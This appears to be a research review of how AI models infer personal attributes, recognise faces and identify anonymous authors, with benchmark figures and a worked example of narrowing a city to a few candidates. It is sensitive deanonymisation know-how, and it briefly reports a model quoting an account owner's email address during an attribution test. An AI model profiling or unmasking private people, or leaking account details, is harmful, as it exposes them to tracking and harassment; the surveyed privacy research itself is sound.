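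The answers also depend on particular posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o infer the age and sex of real Reddit users and cite its evidence, which was typically about 3% of a user's posts. GPT-4o got 52% of the answers right when given only those posts, and 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. The 7.5% must include many cases where the model gave no answer, since guessing everyone's sex would score higher.

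### Reddit comments and model size

Staab and colleagues' main test, from October 2023, used 520 randomly sampled Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The researchers read the comments and recorded any of eight personal attributes they could infer, keeping the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. They then gave nine models the same comments, without tools or forum names. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer 95.2% of the time, which is close to the level of the human labellers.

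The 1,066 labels average about two per profile, out of a possible eight. The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's accuracy on inferable facts only, and most facts about most users were not tested. An answer counted as correct if it matched the labeller's reading of the comments, which the user had not confirmed.

Within Meta's Llama 2 family, the 7B version scored 51% and the 70B version 66%, a gain of 15 percentage points with ten times the parameters. Staab and colleagues saw the same trend across families, but they had to rely on common estimates of the closed models' sizes.

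*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on the 525 synthetic examples. Larger versions did better within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Llama 2 13B did much worse than several smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4 12B beat Qwen3 14B. Training data may explain part of this, since Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, but the two families differ in too many other ways to be sure. Geolocation tests show much the same pattern.

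### Photographs of rooms and belongings

A photograph can reveal its owner's attributes even if nobody is in it. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used multimodal model, inferred from a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall that the occupant lived in Wisconsin. The researchers labelled Reddit photographs by eye, then checked each label against the owner's recent comments. Fewer than 10% of the resulting 554 labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person.

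In April 2024, GPT-4V inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly. The open model CogAgent-VQA scored 66.4%, Google's Gemini Pro 60.8% and the small LLaVA 1.5 13B 53.3%. The ranking of the seven models closely matched their ranking on MMMU, a general benchmark of reasoning about images. Parameter count was a weaker guide to accuracy, since Idefics, with 80 billion parameters, scored below the smaller CogAgent-VQA. These results suggest that this skill improves with general ability, but they can't isolate the effect of size because the seven models came from different makers.

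| Attribute | GPT-4, Reddit comments | GPT-4V, Reddit photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Place of residence | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because, for photographs, naming the right country counted as a correct place of residence. When the label gave a city or state and GPT-4V had to match it, accuracy fell from 87% to 58%. Letting the model zoom in on details raised that accuracy by 6.5 points, or five of 77 photographs.

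When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V plainly, it refused 54.5% of the time and answered 20.6% of all the questions correctly. When refusals dropped to 1.2%, accuracy rose to 76%. Refusals alone don't explain the gap, because GPT-4V would have scored about 35% if it had answered the remaining 45.5% as accurately as it did when it rarely refused. Either it refused the easier questions or it answered less accurately when asked plainly. A low score from a model that often refuses is therefore not evidence that it lacks the ability to infer personal attributes.

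In November 2025, *MultiPriv* extended this kind of test to more than 50 multimodal models and 36 attributes. It concludes that the risk comes more from reasoning than from perception. This fits the dormitory example, where seeing the logo is easy and the useful step is connecting it with a state.

### Reading a whole history

Active users leave hundreds of posts, most of them irrelevant to profiling them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work among four AI agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one removes duplicates and contradictions. On 250 Reddit accounts, AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 attributes per user.

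The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a revision in April 2026 added GPT-5. Its figure of 85% to 92% is the share of verified public figures on Twitter whom GPT-4 could name from the inferred profile. The share varied with the model that built the profile, and was 95% with GPT-5. Du and colleagues had masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, but they told GPT-4 that the target was well known and let it use its knowledge of famous people. That would help little with an ordinary user. The inferred attributes themselves were 82% to 91% accurate. The best-checked results in that range are for academics and PhD students, whose details Du and colleagues compared with their home pages.

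Du and colleagues also used SynthPAI, a set of synthetic users with known attributes, which allows a comparison between models. "One pass" means the model reads all the posts at once, as in Staab and colleagues' method.

| Attribute | GPT-4, one pass | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
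| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 adds only about 2.4 points on average in one pass, and GPT-5 may have seen the dataset in training. Moving to AutoProfiler adds about nine points, but much of that gain may come from how the answers were marked. Khan and colleagues applied a single scoring rule to both methods, with GPT-4o as the model, and got 88.7% for one pass and 88.3% for AutoProfiler. I would therefore not conclude from the nine-point gain that the method matters far more than the model.

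The strongest evidence about real people comes from Khan and colleagues' other test, published in September 2026. It covers 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in tags beside their usernames. The researchers removed comments that stated a user's age or sex outright. GPT-4o got 92.1% of the answers right in one pass, even counting seven users whose histories were too long for it to read. AutoProfiler finished only 144 users and scored 57%. A guessed age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, which favored wide ranges.

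### Photo albums

A model given an album can combine pictures taken months apart. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that a system infers attributes much more accurately when it compares a person's photographs with one another. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test, with 50 invented people who have about 733 photographs each. The systems received captions, extracted text, times, rough locations and labels for recurring faces, but not the pictures themselves.

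The best system, which used GPT-5.4 in several stages, recovered about 61% of the facts about an album's owner. A model that read the whole album in one pass recovered 40%, only slightly more than the 38% recovered by fixed rules with no language model. The evidence for a typical fact was spread over almost a year, and only about one photograph in eight contained any key evidence.

The best system relied heavily on text inside the photographs, and its score fell by 26.5 points without it. Real albums would probably yield less, because 82% of the invented photographs contained readable text, while ten volunteers who inspected their own albums found it in a median of 17%. The volunteers' albums did resemble the test in that 101 of the 120 personal facts they listed took more than one photograph to establish.

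### Which attributes still have room to improve

Language models have little room left to improve at inferring sex from text, and only slightly more for place of birth. They have the most room to improve on age, education and income. GPT-5 in one pass still gets these three wrong about 30% of the time on SynthPAI, even though, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), that dataset pairs its texts with attributes that language models can reliably infer. Accuracy on unselected text should be lower.

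How well models appear to infer a person's occupation depends on how specific the job categories are. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) had models infer occupations from 50 tweets per user, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse with finer categories. "Health worker" is easier to infer than "nurse", but it leaves many more people who could be the user.

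Family details also remain difficult to infer. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, a September 2026 study of chatbot conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking earned high marks on only 45% of its inferences about family composition and 67% of those about current residence.

### Base rates and stereotypes

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could infer nine personal attributes from the text of a single tweet. The tweets came from 1,000 Americans who had described themselves in a survey. Claude's accuracy on race was 79%, the same as if it had always answered "white". It correctly identified 96% of the white people, 17% of the Black people and 22% of the Hispanic people. Claude was more accurate than always giving the most common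 answer only on sex (69% against 54%) and political ideology (35% against 31%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini refused most of the questions.

These results are far weaker than Staab and colleagues', partly because the tweets are short, averaging 92 characters, and partly because Staab and colleagues scored only the facts that a careful reader could work out, while Pagan and colleagues scored every guess the model made. Pagan and colleagues' figures are the better guide to what a model can infer from one post by a random stranger.

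Base rates can't explain all of GPT-4's accuracy, though. Staab and colleagues also had it infer gender from 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people, drawn from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, compared with 82.2% for the best specialised program in an earlier competition on similar data.

Stereotypes are harder to separate from skill, because a stereotype is often a base rate for a narrower group. Assuming that a nurse is a woman improves the average score, since most nurses are women, but it gives the wrong answer for every male nurse. Some tests also undercount the errors that stereotypes cause. Tömekçe and colleagues dropped any label that the owner's comments contradicted. If the labellers took a man's bedroom for a woman's and his comments showed he was a man, the test lost the kind of case in which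 a stereotype gives the wrong answer.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested how well models infer ethnicity from names. In October 2026, raising the reasoning effort from none to high cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 76% to 64% and GPT-6 Luna's from 74% to 61%, largely because the models chose the majority group too often. The same change raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by about two percentage points.

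### How a few attributes narrow the search

In the earlier example of the nurse, suppose the city has 500,000 people. The shares below are invented, and each applies to the people remaining after the previous step.

| Step | Share | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the city | | 500,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1% | 5,000 |
| Is aged 45 to 49 | 12% | 600 |
| Is a separated parent | 10% | 60 |

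Four ordinary facts have narrowed half a million people down to 60, and one more, such as a hobby or a former employer, might leave only a handful. Du and colleagues similarly searched LinkedIn for the ten Reddit users whose inferred profiles looked most identifying. The search filters left fewer than five candidates for each user, and for one, location, occupation, education and sex left a single profile. These were the easiest cases, and even a single matching profile may belong to someone else.

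Now suppose the model overlooks the driving lessons and assumes the A-star is the one introduced in 2010. It then searches for separated nurses in their thirties. The new list may also have about 60 plausible names, but the writer's isn't among them. Nothing about the list reveals the mistake, and adding more correct facts only narrows it to the wrong person.

The risk of such a mistake grows with every attribute. If errors are independent, filtering on location, occupation, age and relationship status would keep the right person 39% of the time with GPT-5's one-pass scores on SynthPAI, and 69% of the time with AutoProfiler's. This assumption fits one set of results well. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models working from names alone got sex right for 94% of 263 users of X, race for 69% and age band for 35%. Multiplying these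 figures gives 23%, which matches the measured share of users with all three right.

A searcher can reduce the risk of excluding the right person by keeping several guesses for each attribute. At GPT-4's overall accuracy on the Reddit profiles, the right person would stay on the list after four filters 53% of the time with one guess per attribute and 82% of the time with three. But three guesses for each of four attributes make 81 combinations, so the list could grow from 60 people to several thousand.

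## Recognising people from their faces

A clear photograph of a face can be enough to identify someone without first narrowing the candidates by town, job and age. A specialised face-recognition system compares the face with a gallery, a stored collection of photographs of people. A general multimodal model has no gallery, but it may name someone whose face it learned in training, or work out the name from other details in the picture, such as a badge, a uniform or a caption.

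### How a gallery search works

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) explains that the system first finds the face in the photograph and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be much the same for any two photographs of one person, whatever the lighting or expression. To search a gallery, the system compares the new template with every stored one and ranks the results by similarity. The person's name comes from whatever accompanies the best match, such as a police record or a LinkedIn page.

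A detective can look through the top 50 candidates, however low their scores. An automatic system whose results nobody checks has to report only the candidates that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, in which a search returns somebody when the person sought isn't in the gallery, but increases misses, in which a search fails to find someone who is in it.

### Sixteen years of falling error rates

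Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these systems. Suppliers submit sealed programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the suppliers never see, mostly police mugshots. In its summary, NIST (2018) reports that 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated a 2013 test exactly and then tried a gallery of 12 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, updated the results for the larger gallery. These are the misses of the best algorithm each time:

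| Date | People in gallery | No threshold, top result only | At most 1 false alarm in 1,000 searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.45% | 10.7% |
| Early 2021 | 12 million | about 0.1% | 3% to 5% |

The 12-million gallery also uses photographs that are harder to match, so its size explains only part of the jump in misses during 2018. Some of the later improvement came from changes to the test. In 2020 NIST removed images that didn't belong in it, such as tattoos of faces, and every algorithm's miss rate fell.

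More recent figures come from NEC's announcements of its NIST results, which give error rates for the 12-million gallery of 0.12% (NEC, 2024), 0.07% (NEC, 2025) and 0.06% (NEC, 2026). These are not directly comparable with the 3% to 5% of 2021 because the threshold is different. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, the test now allows 3 false alarms in 1,000 searches. In 2021 the miss rates of the two best algorithms stayed roughly steady until the limit tightened to about 1 false alarm in 400 searches, then rose quickly, because poor or old photographs of the right person scored no higher than good ones of a twin or a lookalike. The current limit is slightly looser than 1 in 400, so it falls just before that rise.

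Progress has slowed on easy photographs but continued on hard ones. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared algorithms from the previous three years with older ones on NIST's one-to-one tests, which check whether two photographs show the same person. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two-thirds. Klare, who works for the supplier ROC, suspects that some of the remaining mugshot "errors" are twins or mistakes in NIST's labels. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on searches that match border photographs to visa photographs, so these searches still had room to improve.

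A test Grother ran on his own face gives an idea of what the best systems can do. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. The portrait came up first, with a high score, for photographs that included a full profile from 2014 and a driving-licence picture from 2021. A few others failed or gave only weak matches. The test covers one man and a handful of pictures, but most people have worse pictures than these online.

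### The effect of gallery size

In the 2018 test, the most accurate algorithm missed 0.27% of people in a gallery of 640,000 and 0.45% in one of 12 million. Grother and colleagues describe the growth with the formula

miss rate = a × N^b

where N is the number of people in the gallery and a and b are constants that depend on the algorithm. For this one, b was 0.17, so a gallery 19 times as large has about 1.65 times as many misses. Stretching the formula to a billion people, far beyond anything in the test, gives a miss rate of just under 1%.

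Misses grow this slowly because a lookalike has to score higher than the true match to displace it, and few do. The time between photographs and the quality of the picture both matter more than the number of people searched. The same algorithm missed 0.3% of people when the two photographs were taken about two years apart and 1.6% when they were taken about 18 years apart. In 2021, even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20% of people photographed at kiosks, where many faces were tilted down or partly out of the frame.

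All these rates apply to people who are in the gallery, and a searcher seldom knows in advance whether someone is. Precision again falls when few of the targets can be found. If only 100 of 10,000 are in the gallery, a false alarm rate of 3 in 1,000 searches lowers precision to 77%, even with almost no misses. False alarm rates also differ between groups. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of Grother's talk, reports error rates from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 72, depending on the group.

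### What drove the improvement

Between 2013 and 2018 the suppliers replaced their old methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what to look for in an image. Grother and colleagues credit this change with most of the gain. The networks needed a great many examples, which came from the internet. In a webinar for HDIAC (2020), a US defence information centre, Grother listed web-scraping tools, social media and phones with cameras among the things that had made better face recognition possible, along with neural networks and the software to train them.

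The number of different people in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the number of photographs. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) compared two public training sets. The set with about four times as many photographs but only about a quarter as many people gave lower accuracy. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) trained 180 models to separate such effects. Accuracy generally rose with the number of people, though the gains were smaller beyond 100,000. A deeper network helped only a little.

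The loss function, the formula that scores a network's mistakes during training, changed too. Each template can be pictured as an arrow, with photographs of one person pointing in nearly the same direction. Early losses counted a photograph as correct if its arrow was closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's, so 40 degrees from the right person and 45 from the nearest stranger was good enough. Newer losses require it to be closer by a set margin. If the margin is 29 degrees and the stranger stays at 45, the same photograph counts as a mistake until its arrow is within 16 degrees of the right person. This pulls each person's photographs into a tight bundle, which is necessary for a search among millions of strangers. It is hard to say how much of NIST's trend is due to the loss, since the programs are sealed.

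### General models as face matchers

General models are far worse at comparing faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, October 2025) tested open models by showing them two cropped photographs and asking whether both were of the same person. Half of the pairs were of the same person, so guessing scores 50%. The specialised system in the last row has tens of millions of parameters, while most of the others have billions.

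| Model | Ordinary web photographs | Photographs 30 years apart | Average of six test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3 1B | 69.3% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 87.9% | 52.3% | 72.1% |
| InternVL3 38B | 90.1% | 55.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 63.4% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.3% | 66.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.5% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.5% | 59.1% | 76.6% |
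| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 79.3% | 59.1% | 70.3% |
| IResNet-50 (specialised) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.3% |

Larger models recognise faces better only up to a point. InternVL3 gains ten points on average from 1B to 8B and almost nothing from 8B to 38B, and Qwen2.5-VL gets worse from 7B to 32B. Newer releases aren't reliably better, since Qwen2-VL 7B scores higher than its successor of the same size. Training data made more difference to the specialised system. The same network scored 92.8% when trained on artificial faces instead of real ones.

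The gap is wider than it looks from the percentages, because the number of false matches in a search grows with the size of the gallery. A model that wrongly matched 1% of pairs of strangers would return 10,000 wrong people from a gallery of a million. Grother and colleagues calculated that the best specialised algorithms in 2021 could operate with about one false match per five billion comparisons.

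Some of these scores may reflect how a model answers more than how well it recognises faces. LLaVA 1.5 7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six sets, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. A model that says "no" whenever it is unsure would also lose points. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the photo collections' licences didn't allow their use, so the table doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

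### Naming someone from memory

To name a face without a gallery, a model must have seen it with the person's name often enough in training to learn the link. Thousands of captioned photographs of a head of state are online, but perhaps only a few of a local dentist. Accuracy should therefore depend on fame, and the limited evidence is consistent with this. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) tested a model trained on video, sound and text, which recognised fewer than 11% of celebrities. The ones it named reliably were very famous, such as Oprah Winfrey, Justin Bieber and LeBron James. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, did well across the whole list, which suggests that the kind of training data matters too.

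In pilot tests from April 2026, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that InternVL3.5 14B recognised only two of the celebrities tried. It named Barack Obama in four photographs out of four and Cristiano Ronaldo in one out of four. The 2B and 8B versions were similarly limited. These results are surprisingly poor, because one would expect a larger model to have room for more faces and so to recognise minor public figures as well as world leaders.

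*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists cases in which a smaller model seems to outperform a larger one. On 340 questions about celebrities, an 8B model appears to score 7.4 points higher than a 14B model and 1.8 points higher than a 38B model. A list of reversals can't show how often size helps, but it is evidence against performance rising smoothly with parameter count.

### Why public scores can mislead

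Most AI companies train their models to decline to name a private person from a face, and some models also decline to name celebrities. A low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than inability. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision gave little useful information about most celebrity photographs, and attributed this to a policy of blocking human faces. GPT-4V's frequent refusals also lowered its scores on inferring personal attributes.

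Wrong answers help to show whether a model scores low because it can't recognise faces or because it refuses to name them. InternVL3.5 mistook Bruce Lee for the actors Hu Ge, Tony Leung and Lee Min-ho, so it was attempting an answer but failing to recognise him. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have named the person. Suppose a model is shown 1,000 faces, names 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses to answer for the other 950. Its score is 4%, but the share it could name might be anything from 4% to 99%. The score could also jump after a change in refusal policy, even if the model had learned nothing new.

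Context can make a model seem better at recognising faces than it is. If a photograph shows a footballer in a club shirt with a number on the back, a model can get the name from a squad list without recognising the face. A model is more likely to identify a private person from context than from their face, since a conference badge or caption may give the name. Using context also depends on reading and general knowledge, which improve as models grow. Cropping test photographs tightly to the face excludes this ability, whereas scores on whole photographs combine it with face recognition.

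### Private people and access to a gallery

A gallery search can find the dentist in Leeds as easily as a film star, provided that the gallery includes a usable photograph of her. According to Grother, a recent leading algorithm will identify someone if they are in the database and the photographs are good enough and not too old.

Suppose a gallery covers 30% of a country's adults and the algorithm misses 1% of those it should find. It then identifies 29.7% of adults. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises that share to 29.97%, while doubling the coverage raises it to 59.4%. At this level of accuracy, almost all further growth in the share identified comes from adding people to the gallery.

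Police forces and passport offices hold large galleries and restrict who can search them. Public face-search websites build their galleries from pictures on the web, and a person can end up in one through a friend's wedding album or an employer's staff page. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, distinguishes these searches from ordinary image search, which looks for copies of a picture or similar pictures. Face recognition can find a different photograph of the same person, taken years later in another place.

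A general model that can use a face-search service doesn't need to have learned the face in training, because the service does the matching. The model can read the pages the service returns and check whether the age, town and job fit. A more capable model should be better at rejecting lookalikes, which would raise precision, but it still couldn't find someone whose picture isn't in the service's gallery. The general models tested above had no such service, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the combination would perform. For private people, the main variable is who can search which gallery, so a forecast based on model size alone would miss it.

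## Naming the author of an unsigned text

Like face recognition, stylometry (the statistical study of writing style) needs named examples for comparison. An investigator has to collect these examples, but a language model may already have been trained on them.

### Comparing styles

Stylometry relies on small habits that writers rarely notice. One common measure, Burrows's Delta, uses very frequent words such as "the", "of" and "but". It turns a writer's rate of use of each word into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below average. The distance between two writers is the average gap between their z-scores, a and b, over n words:

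distance = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose an unsigned letter has a z-score of 1.5 for "but", and two suspects have z-scores of 1.3 and −0.4. On that word, the letter is 0.2 from the first suspect and 1.9 from the second. A single word can't identify the author, but a hundred or more together can clearly favour one suspect.

*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) dates the modern form of this research to the early 1960s, when statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who had written the disputed Federalist papers, a choice mainly between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Half a century later, stylometry could still distinguish only about 300 authors at once.

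Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of candidate blogs to 100,000. Given three posts from a blog, their program picked out the rest of that blog about 20% of the time. When the program answered only if it was fairly confident, over 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about one blog in ten. The right blog was always among the candidates, and the researchers needed samples from all 100,000 blogs.

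### One text and no candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name a text's author without a pool of candidates. In autumn 2026 they gave five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no writing samples, web access or other tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Claude Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at high reasoning effort and the other three at medium, their default settings.

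The 18,677 texts were either private or very recent. Most of them (15,136) were reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Only one of the researchers, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, handled these reviews, with approval from a university ethics board. Six people contributed another 398 private reviews that they had written themselves. The rest appeared online after 22 September 2026.

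| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Language-processing papers (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
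| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

Each score is the share of correct answers among the texts that the model answered. A random guess would almost never be right, so even DeepSeek's scores show some ability. The rows differ in difficulty, though. For a paper, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues accepted small variations such as an abbreviated first name, and Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.2% under exact matching.

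Fable 5.2's 31% accuracy on Reddit comments depends on the users and forums sampled. The comments came from 32 forums, and each had at least 200 words of the user's own writing, which is long for Reddit. The most active users contributed more comments and were easier to name, so accuracy falls to 24% if every user counts equally. The model named 26% of the 860 users at least once. It gave the correct username for 79% of comments in a forum for the programming language C++, but only 13% in one for anthropology questions.

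A Reddit comment already shows its author's username, so attributing it to that account reveals nothing new. The danger is to someone who posts from a second account, or leaves an unsigned text elsewhere, assuming nobody will connect it with the first account. People may write differently in those places, so attribution could be less accurate there.

Models identify authors much more accurately when they have a list of candidates. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers without saying who reviewed which paper. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1% when it had the 2020 list of 3,672 names. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. Fable 5.2 was therefore right about roughly 90% of the reviews whose writers were on the list.

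### Which clues matter

A model could name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 and 34 recent papers that Pangram 4.1, a program for detecting AI-written text, had labelled human-written. They first asked the model to name two researchers who work on the problem, without asking who wrote the paper. It named at least one co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who the junior and senior authors were, it named at least one co-author for 76%.

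The difference between 53% and 76% is only eight papers. The full text also contains clues other than style. Desai and colleagues removed the names, affiliations and reference lists but left citations in the body, and authors often cite themselves. The test shows that a paper's general topic can't explain all of the accuracy, but not how much of the rest comes from prose and how much from the choice of methods, examples and references.

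A larger test of 789 public reviews gave a clearer result. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, compared with 2% from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. The topic is much less useful for identifying the writer here because many people could plausibly review any given paper.

Self-citation is the most obvious clue in a review. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and for 17% of the other 1,453. This gap overstates the effect of self-citation, because many of the other reviews were largely written by AI, which also makes them hard to attribute. Leaving out the reviews that Pangram labelled as AI raises Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%.

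In most texts, a combination of details identifies the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates, citing its subject, clipped sentences, and menacing dialogue without quotation marks. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The spelling alone would leave millions of candidates, but few of them hold that specialist view.

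Across 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it mentioned the review's layout. This suggests that content matters at least as much as writing style, though, as with photographs, a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

Longer texts contain more clues. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and better-known writers may publish longer pieces, so length may not explain the whole difference.

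### Whether the models had seen the texts before

A model could score highly because it had memorised the texts, without any skill at attribution. Memorisation can't explain the ICML result, because those reviews were never online. Of the other 398 private reviews, 19 had appeared on a public website, but without the reviewers' names.

It is slightly less certain that Fable 5.2 had not seen the public texts in training. Its training data ends in June 2026, before any of them appeared, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, after the researchers had finished collecting them, so later stages of training could in theory have included some. Opus 5.5 was released before any of the public texts appeared, and it still named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author of 35% of the papers.

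Desai and colleagues also found that account details could leak into a test. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, the model quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text the owner had written. The researchers therefore ran nearly all the main tests by accessing the models directly, which kept account details out.

These checks rule out memory of the particular text but not memory of the author's other writing, which is probably what lets a model name the author.

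### Familiarity with the writer

Companies don't publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't count how often a writer appears in it. Desai and colleagues instead gave each model only a name or username and asked how well it knew that person, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very well). They averaged two such answers to get a familiarity rating.

The rating is a good predictor of who a model can name. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's rating had an AUC of 0.89, meaning that if we pick one account the model identified and one it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating 89% of the time. The account's recent activity in the forum was a weaker predictor, with an AUC of 0.78.

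One model's rating of whether a person is known also predicts whether another model can name them. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 35% of public reviews by people Argon rated as known, and for 4.5% of the others. This is probably because companies train their models on much of the same public web.

An imitation test gives more direct evidence that models link a name to a writing style. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, given only each account's username and forum, and then tried to attribute them. It attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 45% of the accounts that it both knew and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader.

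A model that can't identify the writer tends to name someone famous. The blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written an unpublished post. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave the right name, while five of the others named the much better-known blogger Scott Alexander. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, gave a misspelt version of the right name. Assistant training may therefore hide some of a model's ability to identify authors, though one post is very little evidence.

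### Why exposure matters

The link between familiarity and accuracy is only a correlation. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of cause, though for facts rather than styles. The researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

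The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, once with the documents relevant to some of the questions and once without them. Removing the documents made the model much worse at questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that seeing those documents in training causes the higher accuracy.

Accuracy on rare facts also improved with model size, but slowly. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

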